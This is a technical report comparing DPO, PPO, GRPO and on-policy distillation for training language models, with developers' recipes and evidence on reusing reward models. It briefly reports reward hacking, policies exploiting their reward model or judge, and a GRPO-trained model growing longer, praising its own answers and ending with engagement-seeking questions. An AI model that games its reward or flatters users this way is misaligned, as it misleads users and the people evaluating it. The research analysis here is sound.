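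These agents had different training data and starting models, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. A fair test would apply DPO and online reinforcement learning to the same fine-tuned agent. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for 50 steps on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, at a cost of about $350 in search fees. However, they tracked its score only on a sample of the Chinese benchmark and left the result out of the main comparison.

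Results from other teams' agents suggest that the benefit of reinforcement learning varies widely. On the Chinese benchmark, it raised WebSailor-v2's score from 28.3% to 44.1%, but DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. *OffSeeker* therefore provides good evidence that DPO is a cheap way to improve a model after supervised fine-tuning, but weak evidence that online training would add nothing more.

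### Tuning, compute and the judges' preference for length

Uneven tuning probably doesn't explain PPO's lead over DPO in the study by Ivison and colleagues. They tuned both methods on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Helpful and Harmless. PPO's average lead was about 0.7 points on these two datasets and also on the three they hadn't used for tuning.

The difference in compute is a more serious problem. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days, plus ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Ivison and colleagues sped PPO up by generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64. This cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the later updates in each batch then used slightly older responses, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, barely above DPO's 61.0 on the same data. A compromise with smaller batches and four responses per prompt scored 61.4 in 32 hours. PPO's advantage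 in this experiment therefore depended on its slowest version, and a developer could have used the same compute for many more DPO runs.

Benchmarks with language models as judges may also exaggerate the gap, because both people and language models tend to favour longer responses. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, its direct answers became 166 words longer on average and gained about seven bullet points. The model also more often praised its own answers and ended with a question meant to keep the conversation going. Two of the three chat benchmarks they used correct for length or style, which should remove some of the effect. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't report these changes for DPO or PPO, so it's unclear how much length contributed to PPO's lead in chat.

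Ivison and colleagues found a related problem when they continued PPO for three passes over the prompts. The score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, kept rising, but accuracy peaked halfway through the first pass on IFEval and at the end of that pass on GSM8K. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so PPO was partly optimizing for the preferences of the same judge that later scored it. PPO's average lead of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore weaker evidence of a better model than its 2.9-point lead in coding, where the benchmarks run the programs the model writes.

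## What open and closed model developers use and report

Most developers who publish their recipes use more than one method. They often trained the open models of 2024 and 2025 with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For several of the largest open-weight models of 2026, they used reinforcement learning to train specialist models, then merged these into one model. Few of these recipes use PPO with a learned reward model, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Developers of closed models disclose less, and often say they use reinforcement learning without naming the algorithm.

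### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta released the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023. It trained the model first with rejection sampling, in which a reward model picked the responses to train on, and then with PPO.

Other open developers soon adopted DPO after Zephyr-β in October 2023. Mistral used it for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for Tülu 2. Lambert also lists Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B, so developers used DPO on large models too. Lambert says teams use DPO because it lets them test changes to their data quickly. Data often matters more than the algorithm, so a team may accept slightly lower quality in exchange for faster tests.

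Meta used supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO on the first Llama 3 models, which had 8 and 70 billion parameters (Meta, 2024). Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Llama 3* that rejection sampling and PPO had carried over from Llama 2. Meta credited PPO and DPO together with large gains in reasoning and coding. It explained that the model could sometimes write a correct chain of reasoning but couldn't select it, and that preference training taught it to. Meta gave no separate figures for PPO and DPO, so it's unclear whether both were needed.

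### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 405B

Three months later, Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters and no longer used PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had tried PPO, but that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Meta also preferred a simple procedure because, according to the paper, reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale".

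Meta gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't describe how it tuned PPO. Its IFEval result is plausible, since DPO also scored higher than PPO on that test in experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues. If Meta's reward model had the same weakness as theirs, that could have worsened its PPO results.

DPO was only one part of the procedure, which Meta repeated in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from two different models and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. They could also edit the better response, which gave a ranking of three responses instead of two. Meta then took four steps:

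1. It trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
2. It sampled between 10 and 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one with the highest reward.
3. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these responses and other examples.
4. It applied DPO to the resulting SFT model, mostly with the newest preference data.

At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

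The newest comparisons came from the best models of earlier rounds, so the responses were closer to what the current policy would write. This is a form of iterative DPO in which people, not a reward model, label the new pairs. The responses weren't fully on-policy, because the two models that produced each pair could have been trained on different data and with different recipes. Meta kept only pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This removed the weakest preferences, which DPO would have treated like strong ones.

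The reward model affected the policy through the fine-tuning data, even though DPO didn't use it. The reward model also helped to clean that data. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the maximum score. The two measures often disagreed, but combining them found more of the good examples in Meta's internal test.

Selecting responses this way takes a lot of compute. With 20 responses per prompt and a reward model as large as the policy, generation and scoring take 80NL operations per prompt (for N parameters and L tokens per response), while training on one pair with DPO takes 16NL. Meta avoided the compute for PPO's updates but still needed many samples and a reward model, so DPO replaced only part of the pipeline in Llama 3.

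### Meta's changes to the DPO loss

Meta made two changes to stabilise DPO. The first was to leave formatting tokens out of the loss, including the token that ends a response. This token appears in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the DPO loss pushes its probability up in one and down in the other. When Meta included these tokens, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta suspects the conflicting updates were the cause.

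The other change was a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely:

loss = DPO loss − 0.2 × log π(y_w|x)

The new loss term, which has a coefficient of 0.2, addresses the fall in the chosen response's probability. If that response's log-probability drops by 3, the term adds 0.6 to the loss when it sums over all the tokens. If it averages over them, it adds only about 0.002 for a response of 284 tokens, the average length in Meta's preference data. The coefficient's effect therefore depends heavily on how an implementation handles length.

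Meta also removed the margin term that Llama 2 used in the reward model's loss. The term trained the model to leave a larger gap between scores when annotators expressed a stronger preference. Meta found that it helped less as the amount of data grew.

### Checking answers without reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked programming output didn't help and could make it worse. Meta therefore had the model write a solution and unit tests, run them, and revise the solution if anything failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Only conversations that passed every automatic check entered the fine-tuning data, about a million in total.

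Meta could have used the same test results as rewards for PPO or GRPO, but its approach needs no new training algorithm. For mathematics, Meta similarly kept solutions with the correct final answer and used reward models to filter out those with faulty intermediate steps.

### Recipes that combine DPO and reinforcement learning

Many later developers added a reinforcement learning stage but kept DPO. The table lists the main stages, in order, for open models released since 2024.

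| Model | Date | Main stages, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | Rejection sampling, SFT, DPO; six rounds |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | SFT, DPO, GRPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, PPO with verifiable rewards |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning mostly with verifiable rewards |
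| KAT-Coder-V2 | March 2026 | SFT and reinforcement learning for five specialists, distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | SFT and GRPO for specialists, distillation |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning for nine specialists, distillation |

The stages often serve different purposes. Tülu 3 used DPO to train on general preferences, then PPO to improve skills such as mathematics, where a program could check the answer. Its team had compared the two methods on preference data and found DPO slightly better, so Tülu 3 is not an example of a developer choosing PPO over DPO for that kind of data.

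Alibaba first trained Qwen2.5 with DPO, concentrating on mathematics, code and instruction following, with pairs built from correct and incorrect answers. It then used GRPO to optimise against a learned reward model for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Meta put DPO last in Llama 4, after online reinforcement learning. There was no standard order, and these recipes don't show which order is best, because the models differ in many other ways.

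Lambert gives further examples from 2025. Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, like Olmo 3, used DPO on examples with written-out reasoning. Liquid AI applied length-normalised DPO to semi-online data for its LFM2 models, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO, in one offline stage, with a method that classifies responses as good or bad. A generative reward model, which writes out a judgement instead of returning only a number, scored the data. A developer can therefore use a reward model without running reinforcement learning on preferences, as Meta did with Llama 3.

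Lambert thinks DPO works best in recipes like Olmo 3's, which draw training data from many different teacher models, and that it may contribute less to cleaner recipes. Lambert offers this as a personal view, not an experimental result. If it is right, the gain from DPO in one project may not carry over to another, even with the same loss and settings.

### DeepSeek's move away from conventional reward models

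For R1-Zero, an experimental model from January 2025, DeepSeek ran GRPO directly on a base model and used rules to check the answer and its format, instead of the neural reward model that PPO traditionally uses. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's reason, which was that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" during large-scale training. Reward hacking means that the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

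DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct. Such models were also open to reward hacking and would need repeated retraining. These problems count against relying on a learned reward in long training runs, but they don't favour DPO, since rules can replace the reward model wherever a program can check the answer.

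For tasks that can't be scored by rules, such as giving useful advice or writing a good story, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with a generative reward model. This model follows a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and reasons about a response before scoring it. DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model partly because conventional ones need extensive human labelling.

The policy itself serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It gives no scores with this description, so it isn't clear how much better the new judge is than a conventional reward model. If the policy misinterprets a task, it may also reward responses that contain the same error.

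DeepSeek's design has features of both DPO and PPO with a reward model. As in DPO, one network is both policy and reward model, but DeepSeek's network writes an explicit evaluation when it acts as judge. The policy also trains on fresh samples with GRPO, as in other reinforcement learning.

### Merging specialists by distillation

DeepSeek-V4's last training stage is on-policy distillation, rather than DPO or conventional reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trains specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then uses more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single student model, which writes its own responses and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token. This stage replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek used previously.

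The student minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from the teachers:

loss = sum over teachers i of wᵢ × KL(π, πᵢ)

Here π is the student, πᵢ is a teacher and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. This is the same kind of KL divergence as in the PPO objective, but it pulls the student towards a better model instead of keeping it near its starting point.

Take one teacher and a choice between two tokens. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

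0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with log(teacher's probability / student's probability) as that token's advantage. This is 0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second. This estimate is right on average but varies widely between samples. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead.

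Distillation needs no value model because a teacher provides a target for every token. It does need good teachers, and DeepSeek's teachers acquired their skills through reinforcement learning, so the last stage replaces reinforcement learning only as a way of combining those skills. That stage also keeps the training responses fresh, so it fits the third position better than the other two.

Other developers have adopted a similar structure. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou, describes five specialist models in areas such as software engineering and web search. Kuaishou trained each one separately with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them through on-policy distillation.

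Moonshot AI has extended reinforcement learning to more kinds of task across its Kimi models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes one joint reinforcement learning stage, in which the model interacted with real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the training to text and images together. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters by reinforcement learning on general, agentic and programming tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Research notes on the K3 report give the final order as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning of nine specialists, and distillation from all nine. The summaries of the three reports mention reinforcement learning but not PPO, so they are evidence only for the use of reinforcement learning in general.

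### What closed developers disclose

The clearest public accounts of PPO at closed developers date from 2022, when OpenAI reported using it for InstructGPT and Anthropic reported using it to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that it used RLHF but withheld further details of the training method. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as training stages.

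Developers' statements about training vary in how specific they are. A developer that names PPO has identified its algorithm, at least for that model. One that mentions only reinforcement learning could be using GRPO or an unpublished method. The term RLHF is even less specific, so a system card that mentions it doesn't rule out DPO. Many researchers count DPO as a way of doing RLHF. Lambert, for example, describes DPO as solving the RLHF objective without reinforcement learning.

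OpenAI has disclosed more about the methods it sells to customers. It recommended DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, but advised against using it to teach completely new tasks. It recommended reinforcement fine-tuning for specialised tasks that need advanced reasoning. Its DPO guide also suggests supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended for preference pairs written by another model. Customers can set β between 0 and 2 or let the platform choose.

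As of December 2026, OpenAI still offers DPO to some existing customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can't create new training jobs from January 6, 2027, but can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

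This timetable is weak evidence about the merits of DPO, because OpenAI is closing its whole self-serve fine-tuning platform, including supervised fine-tuning. The product is also not evidence of how OpenAI trains its own models, because a customer with a few thousand examples and a preferred tone has a different problem from a developer training a general-purpose model.

### Whether frontier practice favours reinforcement learning

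Many people infer that reinforcement learning must be better than DPO because the leading laboratories use it. There is some support for this inference. These laboratories can run far larger comparisons than academic groups and don't have to publish them. DPO takes much less compute, so a developer that chooses reinforcement learning presumably expects some benefit from it. The 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kuaishou and Moonshot AI also make it hard to argue that using reinforcement learning is only a habit left over from InstructGPT.

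But the inference depends on what the laboratories use reinforcement learning for. Much of it now trains models to solve mathematics problems, write programs and use tools, where automatic checks can supply the reward. Choosing between PPO and DPO for a fixed set of human preferences is a separate question. A laboratory could use reinforcement learning for code and DPO for tone, as some open recipes do.

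Existing infrastructure can also affect the choice. A team that has built systems to generate and score millions of rollouts for programming can use them for preference training with little extra engineering work. Lambert predicted that investment in reasoning models would bring reinforcement learning back into preference training for this reason. A small team would have to build such systems first, which could make reinforcement learning wasteful for it.

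Lambert judges that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most leading laboratories have the engineers to get more from other methods. This informed opinion agrees with the controlled comparisons that gave PPO a modest lead. But outsiders can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of better data, more compute and more staff. Moonshot AI acknowledged in *Kimi K3* that its model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. That model also relied on reinforcement learning, so something other than the use of reinforcement learning must account for the gap.

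Meta has changed methods several times. It used PPO for Llama 2, PPO and DPO for the first Llama 3 models, and DPO without PPO for the 405-billion-parameter model. It then returned to online reinforcement learning for Llama 4 and later chose GRPO over online DPO for its AI characters. Meta had ample compute and staff throughout, so a shortage of either probably doesn't explain its choice of DPO in 2024. Its models, data and goals also changed between these decisions, so the sequence doesn't show a steady move towards a better algorithm.

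Meta's use of DPO for Llama 3 doesn't show that DPO is enough on its own, because Meta also collected new human comparisons over six rounds, used a reward model to select responses, and checked code automatically. A developer who ran DPO once on an old public dataset would be copying only one step of that process.

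## Whether one reward model can serve many policies

A reward model can score a response from any policy, so a developer could use one reward model for many policies. It usually works for other sizes of the same model family and for ranking finished responses. It is less dependable when a developer uses PPO to train a later version of the policy or a policy with a different training history.

### Other sizes and other languages

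InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was used to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters. Labellers, including some who had produced none of the training data, preferred the trained policies to GPT-3 at every size. A reward model can therefore improve a policy almost 30 times its size. But all these policies came from the GPT-3 family and had the same supervised fine-tuning, so this is evidence only about differences in size. A reward model can also be reused for a smaller policy. Ivison and colleagues got their best result for a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

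According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used rejection sampling only with its 70-billion-parameter chat model, then fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected answers. The reward model thus influenced every size, but Meta didn't have to generate and score separate samples for each one.

A change of language is a harder test, because the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its preference data. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models for summarisation in six languages and used each one to improve policies in the other five. Human judges preferred the new policies to the SFT model in up to about 70% of cases. The researchers also translated the preference data and trained a new reward model for each language. With best-of-N sampling and a language model as the judge, reuse won 58.8% of comparisons with the SFT model and translation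 won 57.5%. Reuse did slightly better and needs only one reward model instead of one per language.

A reward model from another language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch limits over-optimization. If a Spanish reward model gives high scores to certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to overuse them. An English reward model may similarly favor certain English words, but a Spanish policy rarely writes them. The direct evidence is weak. A formula that used only the words in a summary explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they didn't.

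The summarisation experiments don't show whether reuse works between unrelated models, because the reward models and policies all started from the same multilingual base model. On the dialogue data, reinforcement learning failed and only best-of-N gave positive results.

### Later versions of the same policy

*Llama 2* says that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as training changes what the policy writes, unless developers also train the reward model on the new samples. Meta therefore collected human comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones with the latest chat models before each round of tuning. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total and trained five successive versions of the policy.

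Later policies may also be harder to judge because their responses are better. Meta's helpfulness reward model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. If a policy improves until most of its responses are good, more pairs will be close in quality, and the reward model's accuracy will fall even if the policy's style stays the same.

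Meta mixed public preference datasets, which contained responses from other models, into its own data and saw no harm from them. It kept them because they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. Refreshing a reward model therefore means adding new pairs to the old ones and training again.

Meta followed a similar routine for its AI characters, which went through 15 versions. After each release, Nie and colleagues collected new data, trained new reward models and rebuilt the set of selected responses for supervised fine-tuning. Neither team tested how much quality it would have lost by keeping an old reward model. But both teams, which had far more resources than most, kept training new ones.

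### Policies with a different training history

Many teams use reward models that others have published. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B to train a Llama policy. Bhaskar and colleagues used one reward model for policies from both the Llama and Qwen families, and PPO improved all four of their fine-tuned policies by 6.5 to 9.3 points. The reward model can't have shared a training history with all four, so a policy doesn't strictly need a common origin with its reward model to improve. However, the reward model was weak at judging precise instructions, and this affected all the policies, which is a risk whenever several policies depend on one reward model.

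A published reward model can also do badly on another team's responses. Meta tested two such models on pairs of responses from its own chat models, where guessing would be right half the time. Open Assistant's reward model ranked 53.8% of the helpfulness pairs correctly and SteamSHP-XL ranked 52.8%, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own helpfulness model. GPT-4, prompted only to choose the better answer, reached 58.6%. Part of the gap may come from Meta's labelling guidelines, because only its own reward models were trained on labels that followed them.

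Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence against reuse with PPO in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark gives a reward model four responses to a prompt and, in most categories, checks whether the one correct response gets the highest score. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, and also used reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from that policy. The table shows five reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass over their data. "Tülu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two collections of preference pairs.

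| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With both datasets, the Llama-based reward model had the higher benchmark score and was better at choosing among finished responses, but PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, from 54.1. PPO with the Tülu-based reward model raised it by 6.3 points, about as much as DPO, which reached 60.3. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because PPO results differed by only about a point between reward models with the same listed settings. The gap also remained when the team weakened the KL penalty.

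Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both built from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training, so even a reward model from the same family can be a poor match. But reward models that started from a later Tülu model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, worked well and gave PPO scores of 59.8 and 59.9. The preference data also mattered. A Tülu-based reward model trained only on Skywork pairs, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, did somewhat worse than one trained on Tülu pairs.

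Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own starting model higher than other reward models do. This could push a Tülu policy towards Llama-like responses without making it more capable, although the team didn't test that explanation. They advise copying the recipe of a successful reward model rather than reusing the finished model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of Bhaskar and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Most of PPO's advantage over DPO in Bhaskar and colleagues' study was on chat benchmarks, while Malik and colleagues averaged nine tests of a wider range of skills. Bhaskar and colleagues also used a KL coefficient one-fiftieth as large. Malik and colleagues tested only one policy and three reward models with a different starting point, so their result is a good reason to test a borrowed reward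 model but not to rule one out.

The same question applies to reward models that write out a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares off-the-shelf judges with judges trained for the task, using each to train a policy. The judges and policies all have 4 billion parameters. When the judges answered directly, the policy's peak Elo rating, a score derived from comparisons, was 476 with the off-the-shelf judge and 961 with the trained one. When the judges reasoned first, the policy with the trained judge peaked at 803 but later fell to 501, while the policy with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542 at the same step. The advantage of a trained judge can therefore disappear if the policy is trained for too long.

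### Why accurate rankings can still give slow training

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be a poor choice for PPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that a given policy tends to write:

reward variance = average of ( score − policy's average score )²

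Reinforcement learning depends on this spread. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each response, which sets how likely that response is. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for that number is

(probability of the response) × ( its score − policy's average score )

If all the likely responses get almost the same score, every gradient is close to zero, even when the scores rank the responses correctly.

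A reward model might score a poor response 0, a good one 0.9 and an excellent one 1.0. A weak policy that writes the poor and the good response half the time each averages 0.45, and each response is 0.45 away from that average. A stronger policy that writes the good and the excellent response half the time each averages 0.95, and each response is only 0.05 away. The reward model ranks the responses correctly for both policies, but the stronger policy gets updates a ninth as large.

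Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to (variance)^(−1/3). In the example, the variance is 81 times smaller for the stronger policy, so the bound is about 4.3 times higher if nothing else changes. They also prove that one reward model can be far better than another for some policies and far worse for others.

Multiplying every score by nine would restore the stronger policy's updates. But it would also enlarge the updates on prompts where the scores already vary widely, and magnify the reward model's mistakes. For the shared objective, it has the same effect as dividing β by nine, so the policy could move further from the reference model.

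The researchers tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using another reward model as the "true reward" in place of people's actual preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy itself and pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which ranks responses in the same order but gives them closer scores. The table shows three of the learned reward models and both versions of the true reward, all on a common scale.

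| Reward | Variance under the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate learned models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Accuracy mattered more later, because gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

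The third row is the closest to reusing a reward model in practice. Of the five models, that one was the most accurate on other models' responses but the least accurate on the policy's own. Its variance was also half that of the model trained only on the policy's pairs. A test on the original preference data would not have revealed either problem.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four published reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. None was best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest reward variance for every policy, and the policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward. A developer therefore needs a reward model with both accuracy and variance, measured on the policy being trained.

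More recent work makes choosing a reward model look even harder. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

The same ranking error in a reward model can harm one policy more than another. Suppose a reward model gives the better of two responses 0.2 and the worse one 0.4. If the policy's average score is 0.5, both responses are below average, so training generally makes both less likely and the error does little damage. If a weaker policy averages 0.1, both are above average, and training reinforces the worse one more strongly. Shang and colleagues devised an accuracy measure that excludes errors that do little damage. It usually predicted the results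 of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

An error in the reward model can even help training. In a simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the policy was much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. Training on these correct scores first moved the policy to the mediocre response, where it stalled. Wrongly scoring that response −1 moved the policy straight to the best one. This error is less useful for a policy that already writes the best response frequently.

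### Choosing, filtering and labelling responses

Low variance in a reward model's scores does no harm in best-of-N sampling, because only their order matters. Errors in the scores also have less effect, because choosing the best of 16 responses makes any one response at most 16 times as likely, whereas PPO can make an overrated response millions of times as likely. This helps to explain why Malik and colleagues found a correlation as high as 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, though all the responses came from one policy.

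The same reasoning applies to filtering training data, as Meta did for Llama 3, and to labelling new pairs for DPO. The DPO loss uses only each pair's label, and compressed scores give the same labels as widely spread ones. A reward model that trains a new policy too slowly with PPO may therefore still work well with online DPO, although none of these studies compared the two.

Using one reward model for several jobs can hide its mistakes. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used preference models to select responses, guide reinforcement learning and compare finished policies. A policy that had learned to exploit its reward model would also score well when evaluated by that model. The team therefore added a second model for evaluation, which compares two responses directly and picks one. Since the two models learned from the same preference data, they may still share some errors.

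### The DPO policy as a scorer

A trained DPO policy can score other models' responses through its implicit reward. Scoring also requires the reference model, so it takes twice as much computation as an ordinary reward model when all the networks are the same size.

The implicit reward's scores are also less reliable on unfamiliar text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares both kinds of reward, trained from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, they did about equally well, with the ordinary reward model more accurate in 52% of cases. On other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90% of cases, and the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at worst.

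One of their tests closely resembles reuse for a new policy. They kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but replaced the responses with new ones from Llama 3 8B models. The ordinary reward model again did better.

The ordinary reward model also gave better results in training. Lin and colleagues applied iterative DPO to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, labelling new responses with either an ordinary reward model or DPO's implicit reward. Ordinary DPO had raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues also found an ordinary reward model more accurate than the implicit reward on newly generated responses.

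In a separate study of implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues proved how extreme this weakness can be in a simple case. In this case, every response is a single token and training changes only the network's last layer. Training on a pair in which "Yes" is preferred to "No" changes only the vectors for those two tokens. If "Sure" and "Never" appear in no pair, the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Their implicit rewards start at zero and remain equal, so the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance.

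An ordinary reward model doesn't have this problem. After an update on one pair, the score of a new response changes in proportion to

h_new · ( h_chosen − h_rejected )

where each h is the network's internal representation of a response. If "Sure" has a representation close to that of "Yes", its score rises too. Real responses have many tokens, and training usually changes the whole network, so the contrast is less stark in practice. In the researchers' tests on real datasets, the implicit reward also left consistently smaller gaps between scores, which would be a further disadvantage if a developer used it for reinforcement learning.

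### A second policy from 100,000 labelled pairs

A hypothetical team has 100,000 preference pairs, with responses from its first SFT model and labels from people. It now wants to train a second policy of similar size from a different model family. The table shows what it can keep under each method.

| | PPO with a reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Keep, to train a reward model | Keep, to train the policy directly |
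| Scorer from the first project | Keep if it passes tests on the new policy, otherwise retrain | Optional; needs the old policy and its reference model |
| SFT and reference models | New | New |
| Value model | New | None |
| Responses for training | New rollouts, which need no human labels | Old pairs, which may be unlike the new policy's output |
| Policy training and tuning | All again | All again |

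The labels are probably the most valuable thing on the list. If each comparison took two minutes, 100,000 would take more than 3,300 hours. PPO and DPO can both reuse the labels, so this saving doesn't favour PPO.

Keeping the finished reward model saves much less, and PPO would still need more compute than DPO. Malik and colleagues used 64 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass, while each PPO experiment ran for two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Retraining the reward model would therefore add only about 8% to the compute for the PPO run. Since a mismatched reward model could waste most of that run, the team should usually start a new reward model from the new SFT model and train it on the old pairs. Another reason to retrain is if the new model uses a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Malik and colleagues avoided combining tokenizers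 because it complicates the software.

The difficulty with reusing old preference pairs for DPO is that the new model might hardly ever write those responses. Suppose the old model gave each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.3, and the new model gives each 0.2. The new model is then about 4 × 10¹⁷ times less likely to write the whole response. Training on such pairs can still help. Ivison and colleagues raised Tülu 2's average score by about four points using DPO on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. The team could also fine-tune the new model on the chosen responses first, as the DPO paper recommends.

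A reward model trained on the old pairs has a similar problem. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) argues that developers can't expect a reward model trained only on other models' responses to work well on their own policy's responses. But the reward model can at least score the new policy's responses, so PPO gives some feedback on them, while DPO on the old pairs gives none.

The team could also combine the two methods without new human labels by running iterative DPO on the new policy's own responses, using the reward model to rank them.

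Before relying on a reward model, the team should have people label some of the new policy's responses to test the model's accuracy on them. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, and a sample of that size measures an accuracy of 65% to within about three points. The team should also check how widely the scores spread over several responses to the same prompt. If accuracy is low, the team can add newly labelled pairs to the old ones and retrain. If the spread is small, it can use the reward model to label pairs for DPO instead of running PPO. Neither measurement reliably predicts how PPO will turn out, so a short trial run, judged by people or an independent model, is worth doing before a full one.
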